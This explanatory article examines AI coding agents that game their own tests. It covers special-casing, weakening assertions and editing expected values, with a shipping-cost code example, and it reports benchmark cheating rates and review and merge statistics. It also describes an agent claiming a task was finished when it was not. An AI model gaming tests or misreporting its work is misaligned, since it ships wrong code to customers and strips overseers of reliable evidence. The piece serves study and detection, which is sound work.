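# What happens after code that games its own tests is merged

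## What does it mean for code to game its own tests?

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a project's files, run commands, and try again when it sees errors. Programmers give these agents bug reports and feature requests, and usually treat the work as done when the tests pass. Sometimes an agent games the tests, which means it makes them pass without producing the behaviour they are meant to check.

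Code can game its own tests in two ways. Special-casing means writing code that returns the right answer only for the inputs the tests use. Test weakening means deleting, skipping or loosening a test, or changing its expected value to match wrong output. Researchers have studied these mostly in training runs and on benchmarks, where the harm is a score that is too high. In a working codebase, other programmers build on the gamed code and customers run it.

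### From a test to a merge

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, often a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. O'Reilly's *Chapter 12. Unit Testing*, from the book *Software Engineering at Google*, describes small tests like these as fast and deterministic, so developers can run them constantly while they work. The check is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, such as "shipping a 5 kg parcel costs $14". Testers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether the output is right. In a unit test, the oracle is usually just the assertion and its expected value, so anyone who can edit the project's files can also edit the oracle.

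A project's tests make up its test suite. In *Self Testing Code* (2014), the software developer Martin Fowler compares the suite to a bug detector that a team builds alongside the product. If someone introduces a fault, the detector goes off while the change is still recent, so the team knows roughly where to look.

A developer (or an agent) works on a branch, a separate line of the code, and runs the test suite there. The developer or agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how reviewers read the diff, the list of lines added and removed, and comment on it line by line while automated checks run against the change. Continuous integration, or CI, means automatically building and testing every proposed change. Fowler's definition in *Continuous Integration* (2024) also requires everyone on the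 team to merge at least daily. Programmers call the build green when every check passes and red if even one test fails.

Merging adds a change to the main branch, from which the team releases the product. According to GitHub's *About pull request merges*, maintainers can by default merge any pull request that does not conflict with the main branch, and checks must pass only if the project requires it.

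Fowler judges a test suite by imagining an imp that can comment out lines of the product code or reverse its conditions but cannot change the tests. *Continuous Integration* argues that if the suite is sound, the imp can't do any damage without making a test fail. Unlike the imp, an agent can often edit the tests, and it can read them before it writes the code.

### A shipping-cost function

Suppose a shop charges $4 per parcel plus $2 per kilogram, and adds $15 for any parcel over 20 kg. The project has three tests:

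```python
def test_light():
    assert shipping_cost(1) == 6

def test_medium():
    assert shipping_cost(5) == 14

def test_heavy():
    assert shipping_cost(25) == 69
```

An honest solution implements the price list:

```python
def shipping_cost(kg):
    cost = 4 + 2 * kg
    if kg > 20:
        cost += 15
    return cost
```

A special-cased solution contains the three expected answers and no price list at all:

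```python
def shipping_cost(kg):
    if kg == 1:
        return 6
    if kg == 5:
        return 14
    if kg == 25:
        return 69
    return 0
```

For the weakened test, suppose the agent's function leaves out the surcharge. It returns 54 for the 25 kg parcel and `test_heavy` fails. Instead of repairing the function, the agent edits the test:

```python
def shipping_cost(kg):
    return 4 + 2 * kg

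def test_heavy():
    assert shipping_cost(25) == 54   # previously 69
```

All three versions give a green build. Then a customer orders something that weighs 30 kg, which no test covers.

| Parcel | Honest solution | Special-cased solution | Weakened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | $79 | $0 | $64 |
| 10 kg | $24 | $0 | $24 |

The special-cased function ships almost everything free, so the shop would probably notice the same day. The version with the weakened test charges the right price for parcels up to 20 kg but $15 too little for heavier ones. The shop could miss this mistake because the code produces no error message and $64 is a believable price.

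Special-casing leaves the existing tests correct, and one more test (for 10 kg, say) would expose the function. After the weakening, `test_heavy` passes only if the price is wrong, so the build will fail if a programmer later restores the surcharge. Such a test is called fault-enforcing.

### The forms that gaming takes

Real cases are seldom as crude as the lookup above. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on using tests as the training signal for coding agents, sorts suspicious behaviour into seven kinds. The team found this behaviour by running an automated review over agents' logs. Four of the kinds concern where an agent found its answer or how it reasoned about the benchmark's grader. For example, an agent might copy a published fix, which may work well in production. The other three kinds affect what ends up in the codebase.

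The paper's term for altering whatever decides right from wrong is test-oracle tampering, and it covers most of what test weakening means:

- An agent can loosen an assertion. If `== 69` becomes `> 0`, the test still runs and still counts as a pass, but it would accept $54 or $5,000. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a comparison of agent-written and human-written tests in open-source projects, counts an assertion as strong if it pins down a specific output, a particular change of state or some non-trivial property. Loosening takes that away.
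- A skip marker tells the test runner to leave a test out, and a related marker tells it to expect the test to fail. The test stays in the file, where a reader may take it for working protection, and nothing checks the surcharge any more.
- Changing the expected output is the edit from 69 to 54. The same edit can happen in a "golden file", a stored copy of correct output against which the test compares the program's current output.
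- A snapshot is a stored output that the testing tool records from the program itself, for instance the text of a web page. Updating it records the output afresh. If the program is wrong at that moment, its wrong output becomes the standard for every later run.

In the same taxonomy, evaluation-harness tampering leaves the test unchanged but alters the code or settings that control which tests run, how long they may take, and how often a failing test is retried. In the shop's case, `test_heavy` would still contain the correct value of 69, but the build would no longer run it.

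Visible-test overfitting, as the Qwen Team call it, is special-casing. In their example, an agent working on Carbon, a PHP library for dates, saw that the visible tests set the library's default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, so it added a branch that depends on whether the factors are the default ones. A reviewer could easily read this as a design decision, and *The Verification Horizon* claims only that the patch may be overfitted. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, describes a similar patch that branches on some number or literal to send the case from the bug report down a different path, leaving the defect in place. Code can also special-case a test without checking for a particular value. *TestJack* (2026), an audit method for coding benchmarks, includes code that catches every possible error and re-raises it as the one type the test expects. In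 production, such code could make a full disk appear in the logs as a badly encoded file.

*TDFlow* (2025) and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also list much the same categories: weakened assertions, disabled or deleted tests, and hard-coded outputs. The vocabulary is therefore fairly settled, but fitting one of these categories is grounds for suspicion more than proof. The Qwen Team's own example of test-oracle tampering is an agent that was told to leave the tests alone but added a new file to the test folder of the web framework Django to reproduce a bug. The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it didn't weaken any existing test.

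### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosure

The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the testing and safety document that Anthropic released with its model in February 2025, gave an early public account of this behaviour in a commercial product. Its section "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests" reported that the model occasionally resorted to special-casing when it worked as a coding agent. This usually meant returning the expected test values directly instead of implementing a general solution, but the model also sometimes modified the tests to match its code's output.

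Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging the failures. It sometimes added special cases for the troublesome tests, but only after repeated failures. Anthropic names three circumstances that made this more likely: the model struggled to find a comprehensive solution, the tests had conflicting requirements, or the edge cases did not fit into a general framework. If the same pattern holds in ordinary use, gamed code will be concentrated in the difficult parts of a project, where a human reviewer is also least able to see at a glance what the right behaviour would be.

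Some later figures in *The Verification Horizon* are consistent with this. In the Qwen Team's training data, about 60 percent of all attempts passed the task's tests, compared with 47 percent of attempts that involved test-oracle tampering and 52 percent of those that involved visible-test overfitting. Agents may turn to these methods when a task is going badly. But these are correlations, and the figures would look similar if the tampering failed because the team had already hardened the environment against it.

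Anthropic traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's attempts are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model can raise its score in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Testing with users did not reveal the problem because it was infrequent in normal use and appeared mostly after many attempts. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. The company put partial mitigations in place before launch and advised customers to watch for long cycles of editing and testing on one file, comments that suggest test-specific handling, and unexpected changes to test files. The comments are useful because the model often, though not always, labelled its special cases.

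This account comes from a company describing its own product. The company had little reason to invent the problem, so the account is good evidence that the behaviour existed. But it uses words like "occasionally" and gives no rate, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour was. Anthropic's next system card again attributed the tendency to the earlier model, in a passage that Taucher (2025) quoted in an online discussion.

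### Mistakes and corrections that look the same

If the shop had abolished its heavy-parcel surcharge the week before, the same edit from 69 to 54 would be correct, and leaving 69 in place would be the error. The diff would be identical in both cases. The unit-testing chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* says that the ideal test never changes unless the system's requirements change. By that standard, a reviewer who sees a changed expected value should look for a changed requirement and for the person who decided on it.

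*FrogNano* gives a real example of a legitimate test change from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy used to raise an error when asked for the minimum of no values, and a test required that error. The accepted fix deliberately removed the error, so an agent is right to rewrite the old assertion to expect an infinite value, and *FrogNano* explicitly classes this as no weakening. Tests can also be wrong from the start. The Qwen Team found one that required a misspelt output message, so working solutions failed. Skips can be legitimate too, since a test may have to skip versions of underlying software that lack the relevant feature. *The Verification Horizon* warns against confusing this with tampering.

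An honest mistake can also produce wrong code that passes its tests. If a programmer types `kg >= 20` where the price list requires `kg > 20`, all three shipping tests pass because none of them covers a parcel of exactly 20 kg, and a customer who sends one pays $59 instead of $44.

Agents also write tests with such gaps. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, researchers checked agents' tests against mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberate fault. In one task, on the document manager paperless-ngx, the mutant replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a line that returns 0. All three assertions that the researchers examined in the test by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still held, because the agent had picked a scenario in which doing nothing gives the correct result. The test was bad, but the agent had not weakened a good one to produce it. *Beyond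 Test Presence* found that agents are only somewhat more prone than humans to write weak assertions. A weak assertion on its own is therefore poor evidence of gaming, and a diff that weakens a strong assertion is considerably better evidence.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent asked to rebuild an interactive web application, with a page test that checked only for three fixed strings. The agent produced a static page with those strings and no working feature. *Rebuild Dossier* blames the specification, arguing that a compliant agent builds whatever the test requires. That is fair if the agent had nothing else to go on. But if it could tell that the page was supposed to do something, the result is hard to distinguish from special-casing.

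Developers encounter all of this as a remark in a log. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, reports that his agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it seven times in a single build. At least one complaint was valid, since a test meant to recreate a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of two operations) never ran the race. He also admits that he does not usually read the logs and had to ask Claude to search them for such cases. This is one developer's experience. He trusts the test run most because it is deterministic. That is reasonable up to a point, but a passing run shows only that the code and the test agree, which they will after a rewrite whether the test or the code was wrong.

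*TestJack* recommends changing the input slightly to detect special-casing, which works fairly well. At 26 kg the honest function returns $71 and the special-cased one returns $0. The method also involves searching for values that the code and the tests share, though a person has to judge each match, because a shared 0 or empty string usually means nothing. Remarks in the agent's log about just getting the test to pass count only as supporting evidence. Changing the input does not help with a weakened test. At 26 kg the version with the weakened test returns $56, and whether that is wrong depends on the shop's price list, which may not be in the repository.

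## How often does such code get merged?

Nobody appears to have counted gamed tests or special-cased code in merged pull requests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) has the closest count. It reports that 458 existing tests lost all their checks in merged pull requests that an agent had worked on. Some of those changes may be innocent, and the count would miss most forms of gaming.

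An estimate therefore has to combine how often agents game tests, how often a reviewer stops them, and how much of the agents' work gets merged. The figures come from different code and different models, so multiplying them gives an order of magnitude at best.

### How often agents game tests

You can't tell from a passing test whether an agent gamed it, because honest work passes too. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, solves this problem by using tests that an honest solution should fail. The researchers took tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the shipping example, the price list would still give $14 for a 5 kg parcel, but `test_medium` would require $15. An agent that passes must have departed from the specification, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats, and the ideal score is zero.

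Some alterations change a single expected value, as in that example. Others keep the correct assertion and add a second that contradicts it. The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten attempts with feedback on what failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification.

The guarantee that every pass is a violation may not always hold. In one published example, from the astronomy library Astropy, the altered test requires an error message to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to access it. A message that mentions both would pass, and it is debatable whether such a message breaks the specification. But when the researchers hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate fell almost to zero, so few attempts pass by accident.

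When a single value was changed in tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, cheating rates ranged from 39 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 76 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the corresponding tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained programming problems. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the short problems. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory assertions, its rate fell from 92 percent under a looser prompt to 1 percent under the strictest. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions, it fell only from 66 to 54 percent.

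These scores are for models from 2025, and they don't measure how often agents game tests at work. Anthropic described special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as occasional, yet the model cheated on 70 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value. These can both be true because the benchmark measures what an agent does when it has no honest way to pass, and most programming tasks can be passed honestly.

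Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models mostly special-cased when only one value was wrong. A search for suspicious test edits in merged code would therefore miss much of the cheating by OpenAI's models here.

Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding tasks, and has corrected figures it published for them (Anthropic, 2025). For 2026, *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a hacking rate of 37.5 percent on impossible coding problems, or 20 percent with a prompt that discourages hacking. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose rates may differ. These figures can't be compared with those from *ImpossibleBench*, which uses different tasks, but they suggest that the behaviour had become less common without disappearing.

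OpenAI's closest recent figures are in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But an agent can rewrite a test without leaving the repository it is supposed to work on, so Astra's result doesn't show that it never games tests.

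Estimating how often agents game tests in ordinary work would require knowing how often they have no honest way to pass, and nobody seems to have measured that. If it happened in 5 percent of tasks, agents would game between 1 and 2 percent of all tasks at the two Mythos Preview rates. The 5 percent is invented, and the estimate leaves out agents that game a test when they could have done the work properly.

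### Who looks before the merge

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61.4 percent of 33,596 pull requests written wholly or partly by coding agents. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that identifies agents mainly by branch names, and were in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks for projects they like).

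"Recorded" means that a person or a program left a comment. If a maintainer read the whole diff and approved it without writing anything, the pull request still counts as unreviewed. The 61.4 percent is the share with no recorded review by either people or AI tools. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) repeats it as the share without human review, but the share without visible human review is 84 percent, because AI tools were the only reviewers on nearly 23 percent of the pull requests. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16 percent, and over a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent. Duma and colleagues put most of the other human comments in a category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

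The low overall share of agent pull requests (PRs) in which a person took part may have more to do with the projects than with who wrote the code. In repositories where the dataset also has human-written PRs, a person took part in 30.1 percent of the agent PRs and 30.8 percent of the human ones. In the other repositories, the share for agent PRs was only about 10 percent, but the dataset has no human-written PRs there to compare.

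The sample also includes unmerged pull requests (PRs), and those that a project ignores get no review either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more useful here because it reports on merges. In an average project, 34.5 percent of agent PRs and 30.5 percent of human PRs were merged with no human review. The figures are close, but the person who reviews an agent PR is most often the one who gave the agent its task, whereas human PRs routinely involve a second person. The person who assigned the task is well placed to know whether the price of a heavy parcel was supposed to change, but may also be keen to see the task finished.

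When people do review AI-generated code, they don't seem to rush. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 45 percent of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68 percent of those reviewed only by humans. The lower rate doesn't show that the AI reviewers caught faults, because contributors abandoned more of the AI-reviewed pull requests, and among 98 of these that closed without a merge, 60 percent had received comments that were mostly noise.

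None of these studies measured whether a reviewer notices a gamed test. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models assigned to spot cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. An ordinary reviewer, human or AI, has many other things to look for and would probably do worse. Even if every pull request got a check as good as the one on the SWE-bench tasks, gamed code in the invented example above would still remain in roughly a third of a percent to one percent of tasks.

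### How much agent work projects merge

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, used the same popular repositories from AIDev. The share of agent PRs that added or modified a test file rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July. Whether a pull request contained tests made little difference to its chance of a merge, except in the case of the agent Devin:

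| Agent | Merged, with test changes | Merged, without | Median time to close, with test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.2% | 86.2% | under a minute |
| Claude Code | 72.1% | 70.6% | 4 hours |
| Cursor | 71.6% | 75.6% | 7 hours |
| Copilot | 56.8% | 53.8% | 24 hours |
| Devin | 44.1% | 60.6% | 39 hours |

The merge rates cover pull requests that had closed by the time of the study. Codex wrote about two thirds of the whole sample, and half of its pull requests with test changes closed within a minute of opening, too quickly for anyone to have reviewed the diff on GitHub. Developers may have read the changes in Codex first, but the data wouldn't show that.

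Haque and colleagues did not look at what the tests check. They would have counted a pull request as including tests even if an agent had rewritten `test_heavy` to expect $54, or had deleted `test_heavy` from a file with other tests in it.

Gamed pull requests may well merge at a higher rate than the table suggests. Milanese and colleagues cite Ehsani and colleagues' finding that unmerged agent PRs fail CI more often than merged ones, and a successfully gamed test removes a reason for CI to fail. Reviewers would have to catch a good part of the gaming to offset this effect.

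### What merged test changes look like

Milanese and colleagues studied only merged pull requests. They collected 114,134 from 391 Java repositories, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They call 18,375 of these agent-supported because a branch name, label, author or co-author line pointed to Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor or Devin. They treat the rest as human-written, although some developers will have used an agent that left no trace. Most of the projects are small, with a median of three stars. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours for agent-supported pull requests and 9.7 hours for human-written ones.

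Agents do more of their work in projects that test less, so comparing overall rates is misleading. Across the whole dataset, about 60 percent of both agent-supported and human pull requests change test code. Milanese and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to compare pull requests of the same size within the same repository. In a typical repository, 55 percent of agent-supported pull requests change test code, against 46 percent of human ones.

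They report most differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups have equal odds. The ranges cover three situations: the test exercises production code that the pull request changes, the test accompanies unrelated production changes, or the pull request changes only tests.

| What the pull request does | Odds ratio, agent-supported to human | Difference per 100 pull requests |
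|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 1.50–1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies an existing test | 0.70–0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes a test | 0.51–0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

Agent-supported pull requests delete tests less often than human ones, even when the test exercises the code that has just changed (3.7 percent against 4.6 percent), which is where an agent would have most to gain. This suggests that agents don't routinely delete tests wholesale to make builds pass, assuming reviewers would let such deletions through.

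A low total could still include some bad deletions. Milanese and colleagues cite Pinto and colleagues (2012), who found that when developers delete a failing test, the code it tested has usually been removed too. An agent that neglected this cleanup but occasionally deleted an inconvenient test would also delete fewer tests than a human. Developers may also give agents tasks that don't affect old tests, and reviewers may have sent back the worst changes before they were merged.

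Only 6.4 percent of the test methods that agent-supported pull requests added lacked an assertion or other check of their own, compared with 10.6 percent in human pull requests, so the new tests don't look empty either. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests ran 44.5 percent of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6 percent for human tests, but only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups. Differences in test smells, which are signs of poor test design, were borderline.

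When agents modify an existing test, they are more likely than humans to add an assertion (odds ratio 1.31) and about equally likely to remove one. Milanese and colleagues say these measures don't show whether an edit strengthens or weakens a test. If the text of an assertion changes, they record one assertion removed and one added. Changing `== 69` to `== 54` in the shipping test would therefore count as adding an assertion, and so would loosening it to `> 0`. The count would be the same if the shop really had abolished its surcharge, and the researchers did not check what each change was supposed to do.

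Other kinds of weakening, such as a skip marker or a new golden file or snapshot, leave the assertions untouched.

Special-casing is even harder to see in this data because it happens in the production code. Milanese and colleagues measured coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, in the 95 repositories they could build, and detected no difference in how well the two groups covered their production changes. But special-cased code can have high coverage. The three shipping tests run six of the seven lines in the body of the special-cased function. They miss only the final `return 0`, which would set the result for nearly every customer.

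The remaining 458 tests lost every check. They make up 0.79 percent of the test methods that agent-supported pull requests modified, compared with 0.49 percent (1,658 tests) for human ones. The losses are heavily concentrated in a few projects, so this difference doesn't mean that agents are 60 percent worse in general. According to the statistical model, agents are much less likely than humans to strip a test in a typical repository. They do it more often than humans in an estimated 22 percent of repositories, and the difference is clear in seven. Some of these tests may have had their checks moved into helper methods, which the researchers did not inspect. They conclude that their data don't establish whether agents weaken tests more often than developers.

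If each of the 458 tests came from a different pull request, this one form of weakening would affect 2.5 percent of the 18,375 pull requests that agents supported, which is a rough ceiling. The true share must be well below that because a few pull requests account for many of the losses, although the analysis tool could not trace about 8 percent of modified test methods across both groups.

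## What does a passing build still tell a team?

Gamed changes may be a small share of what a team merges, but they cast some doubt on every passing build. How much this matters depends on what the team uses the build for.

### Merging, releasing and tracing faults

The most familiar use is deciding whether to merge. A reviewer who sees that every check has passed can leave the arithmetic to the tests and concentrate on the design. In the shop example, the agent left out the $15 surcharge and changed `test_heavy` to expect $54. A reviewer who trusts the build won't work out the price of a 25 kg parcel by hand. (Some developers merge before the checks have run, and then the build can't inform the decision at all.)

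Releases often depend on the build even more, because people seldom reread the code before a release. Some teams have a script that releases the main branch whenever its build passes. By then the weakened test is part of the suite and passes every time, so the pricing code looks better tested with each release.

When something breaks, programmers also use passing tests to decide where not to look. Suppose the shop's accountant notices that the carrier's bills exceed what customers pay for shipping. A programmer finds a passing test called `test_heavy`, assumes that the function prices heavy parcels correctly, and checks the carrier's rates and the payment system first.

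The project's history may not help her. Developers often trace a fault by running a test on older versions of the code until they find the change that made the test fail. But each version has its own copy of the test. If the function included the surcharge before the agent rewrote it, the old code passes a test that expects $69 and the new code passes a test that expects $54, so no version fails. When she restores the surcharge, the build fails because the weakened test is fault-enforcing and still expects $54.

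### How much a green build is worth

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a team's confidence. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 800 are correct and pass their tests. Tests that haven't been gamed catch 80 percent of the 200 faulty changes, so 40 get through. The team sees 840 passing builds, 4.8 percent of which contain faulty changes.

Suppose the agent games the tests on half of the faulty changes, so those 100 always pass. The tests still catch 80 of the other 100. That leaves 120 faulty changes among 920 green builds, or 13.0 percent.

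| Faulty changes that the agent games | Faulty changes with a green build | All green builds | Share of green builds that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 56 | 856 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 120 | 920 | 13.0% |
| All 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

In the last row every build is green, so the team knows no more than it did before running the tests. In the third row the agent appears to have improved, because its success rate rises from 84 to 92 percent.

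If faults are independent, the chance that a release of ten green changes contains at least one faulty change rises from 39 percent without gaming to 75 percent with 100 gamed changes. Better tests don't help much as long as the agent can game them. If honest tests caught 95 percent of faults, 1.2 percent of green builds would be faulty without gaming, but 11.6 percent would be faulty if half of the faulty changes were gamed.

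Half is probably far too high for ordinary work. The second row, where the agent games 2 percent of all its changes, is closer to the earlier rough estimate, which also depended on an invented figure. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a trial of four coding agents, gives some reason for optimism. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the task asked for new tests. They never added a skip marker, and their versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. Comparing the two sets of results can expose weakened tests, but it would miss code that special-cases the original tests.

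### Why the agent's failures matter most

An agent has little reason to game a test that its code already passes. The 100 gamed changes in the example all come from the 200 where the agent failed. They do so much damage because those 200 are the only changes where the tests had a failure to detect.

The evidence that real gaming follows this pattern is indirect. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually resorted to special-casing after repeated failures. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played text versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle with built-in ways to cheat, and they mostly cheated more as the games got harder. The game results support the general tendency but don't show how often models cheat when writing code.

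An agent's passing tests can also be uninformative even when the agent hasn't gamed them. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents included recent ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They could write and run their own tests, but they never learned the results of the hidden tests that checked every stage.

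In 73.8 percent of stages, the last test that the agent ran was green. Only 52.7 percent of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. What had happened in the previous stage was a far better guide:

| Previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages with a green self-test that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
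| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A team that knew how the previous stage had gone would have learned almost nothing more from the agent's green result. Red results weren't much more informative, since 45.2 percent of the stages that ended red passed the hidden tests. The agents blamed 321 of their 367 red results on older or unrelated problems, but they had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases.

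Wang and colleagues looked at stages where the hidden tests failed even though the agent's tests addressed every requirement and the earlier work was sound. The usual causes they found were wrong logic, a misread specification or a missed case, and they don't attribute the gap to gaming. An agent that misunderstands the price list will often write the same misunderstanding into its test.

These self-tests are also narrower than a full CI build, which includes the tests the project had before the agent started work. In *FeatureArc*, only 3.3 percent of the finished features whose new behaviour worked had broken something that worked before. So a passing build may still be decent evidence that a change hasn't broken the rest of the product, even when it is weak evidence that the new part works.

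### From passing tests to usable code

In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a small comparison between test results and manual review. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests those developers had written for their own solutions.

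The agent passed those tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one was missing core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable.

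This gap comes from everything else that maintainers want from a change, not from gaming, since METR checked for special-casing and found none. METR did the review partly to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in an earlier trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up, although METR considered the trial method unreliable by then.

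METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) describes a larger review. Four active maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 issues, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted only 68 percent of the human solutions, which shows how much such judgements vary.

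METR adjusted for this and found that maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. Some were rejected for bad style or for not following the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the issue, which a team would hope its tests would catch. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more that passed without properly fixing the issue. With later Claude models, the objections shifted towards code quality.

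Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to a reviewer. The maintainers had no CI results and were told to overlook missing tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations behind.

Newer models probably do better. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that the project's maintainer considers essential for merging. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 percent on the main set of 100 tasks. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 in October, on a revised version of the benchmark. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and neither is a merge rate.

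### A library that the tests never used

In METR's reviews, the agents couldn't see the tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents that could run the tests as they worked with agents that couldn't. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to take an interactive data table written in React and rebuild it in Angular, another framework for web applications. The agent had to deliver a reusable library, which is code that other programmers can build into their own applications.

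A hidden suite of 222 tests compared the new table with the original. Since you can only see a table work inside an application, the tests operated a small demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests at any time. It saw each test's name and whether it had passed, but not its code.

The researchers also inspected how the delivered code handled selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. They recorded a failure if the demo page implemented a feature itself and the library's version was missing or unused.

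| Model | Could run the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a missing or unused part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 222 in all six runs | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 161 once, 221 or 222 in the other five | 5 of 6 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent never used the tests it was offered, and it delivered a real library. In the 11 runs where the agent did use them, every score was almost perfect, but in seven of those runs at least one part of the library was missing or unused.

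To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to one of Claude's working libraries broke 12 of the 29. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent said it had finished the reimplementation, but it had put everything in one 1,758-line file with no library.

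Ma and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because the tests were fair and the demo page did what they checked for. But the tests were meant to check the library, and they passed without it. A shop could have the same problem if its tests covered only the checkout page. An agent could write the correct prices into that page and leave the shared `shipping_cost` function broken, and the build would keep passing until the invoicing program called the function.

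In four of Claude's six runs with tests, all the parts that the researchers inspected worked through the library, so the study doesn't show that these models generally produce broken libraries. It also doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, because it covers one task, one product and two models, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions. The scores for the runs without tests also depend on demo pages that the researchers wrote by hand afterwards. The tests had to go through a demo page because of what the agent was building. Tests that call a library directly would have made this particular shortcut impossible.

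### Code that no test runs

A test can't fail because of a line it never runs. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how much agent-written code a project's existing tests run. They rebuilt 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, removed any test changes the agents had made, and ran each project's whole test suite.

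The existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the new or changed lines in Java but only 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, they ran none of those lines, so the build could pass with no gaming and no check of the new code.

Agents' own tests usually did not increase coverage of the new code. Across pull requests that included test changes, coverage rose from 70.5 to 86.1 percent in Java and from 24.8 to 34.5 percent in Python, but only 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones showed any gain. Many of the Java pull requests already had full coverage. In the Python ones, agents often added tests that ran other parts of the program.

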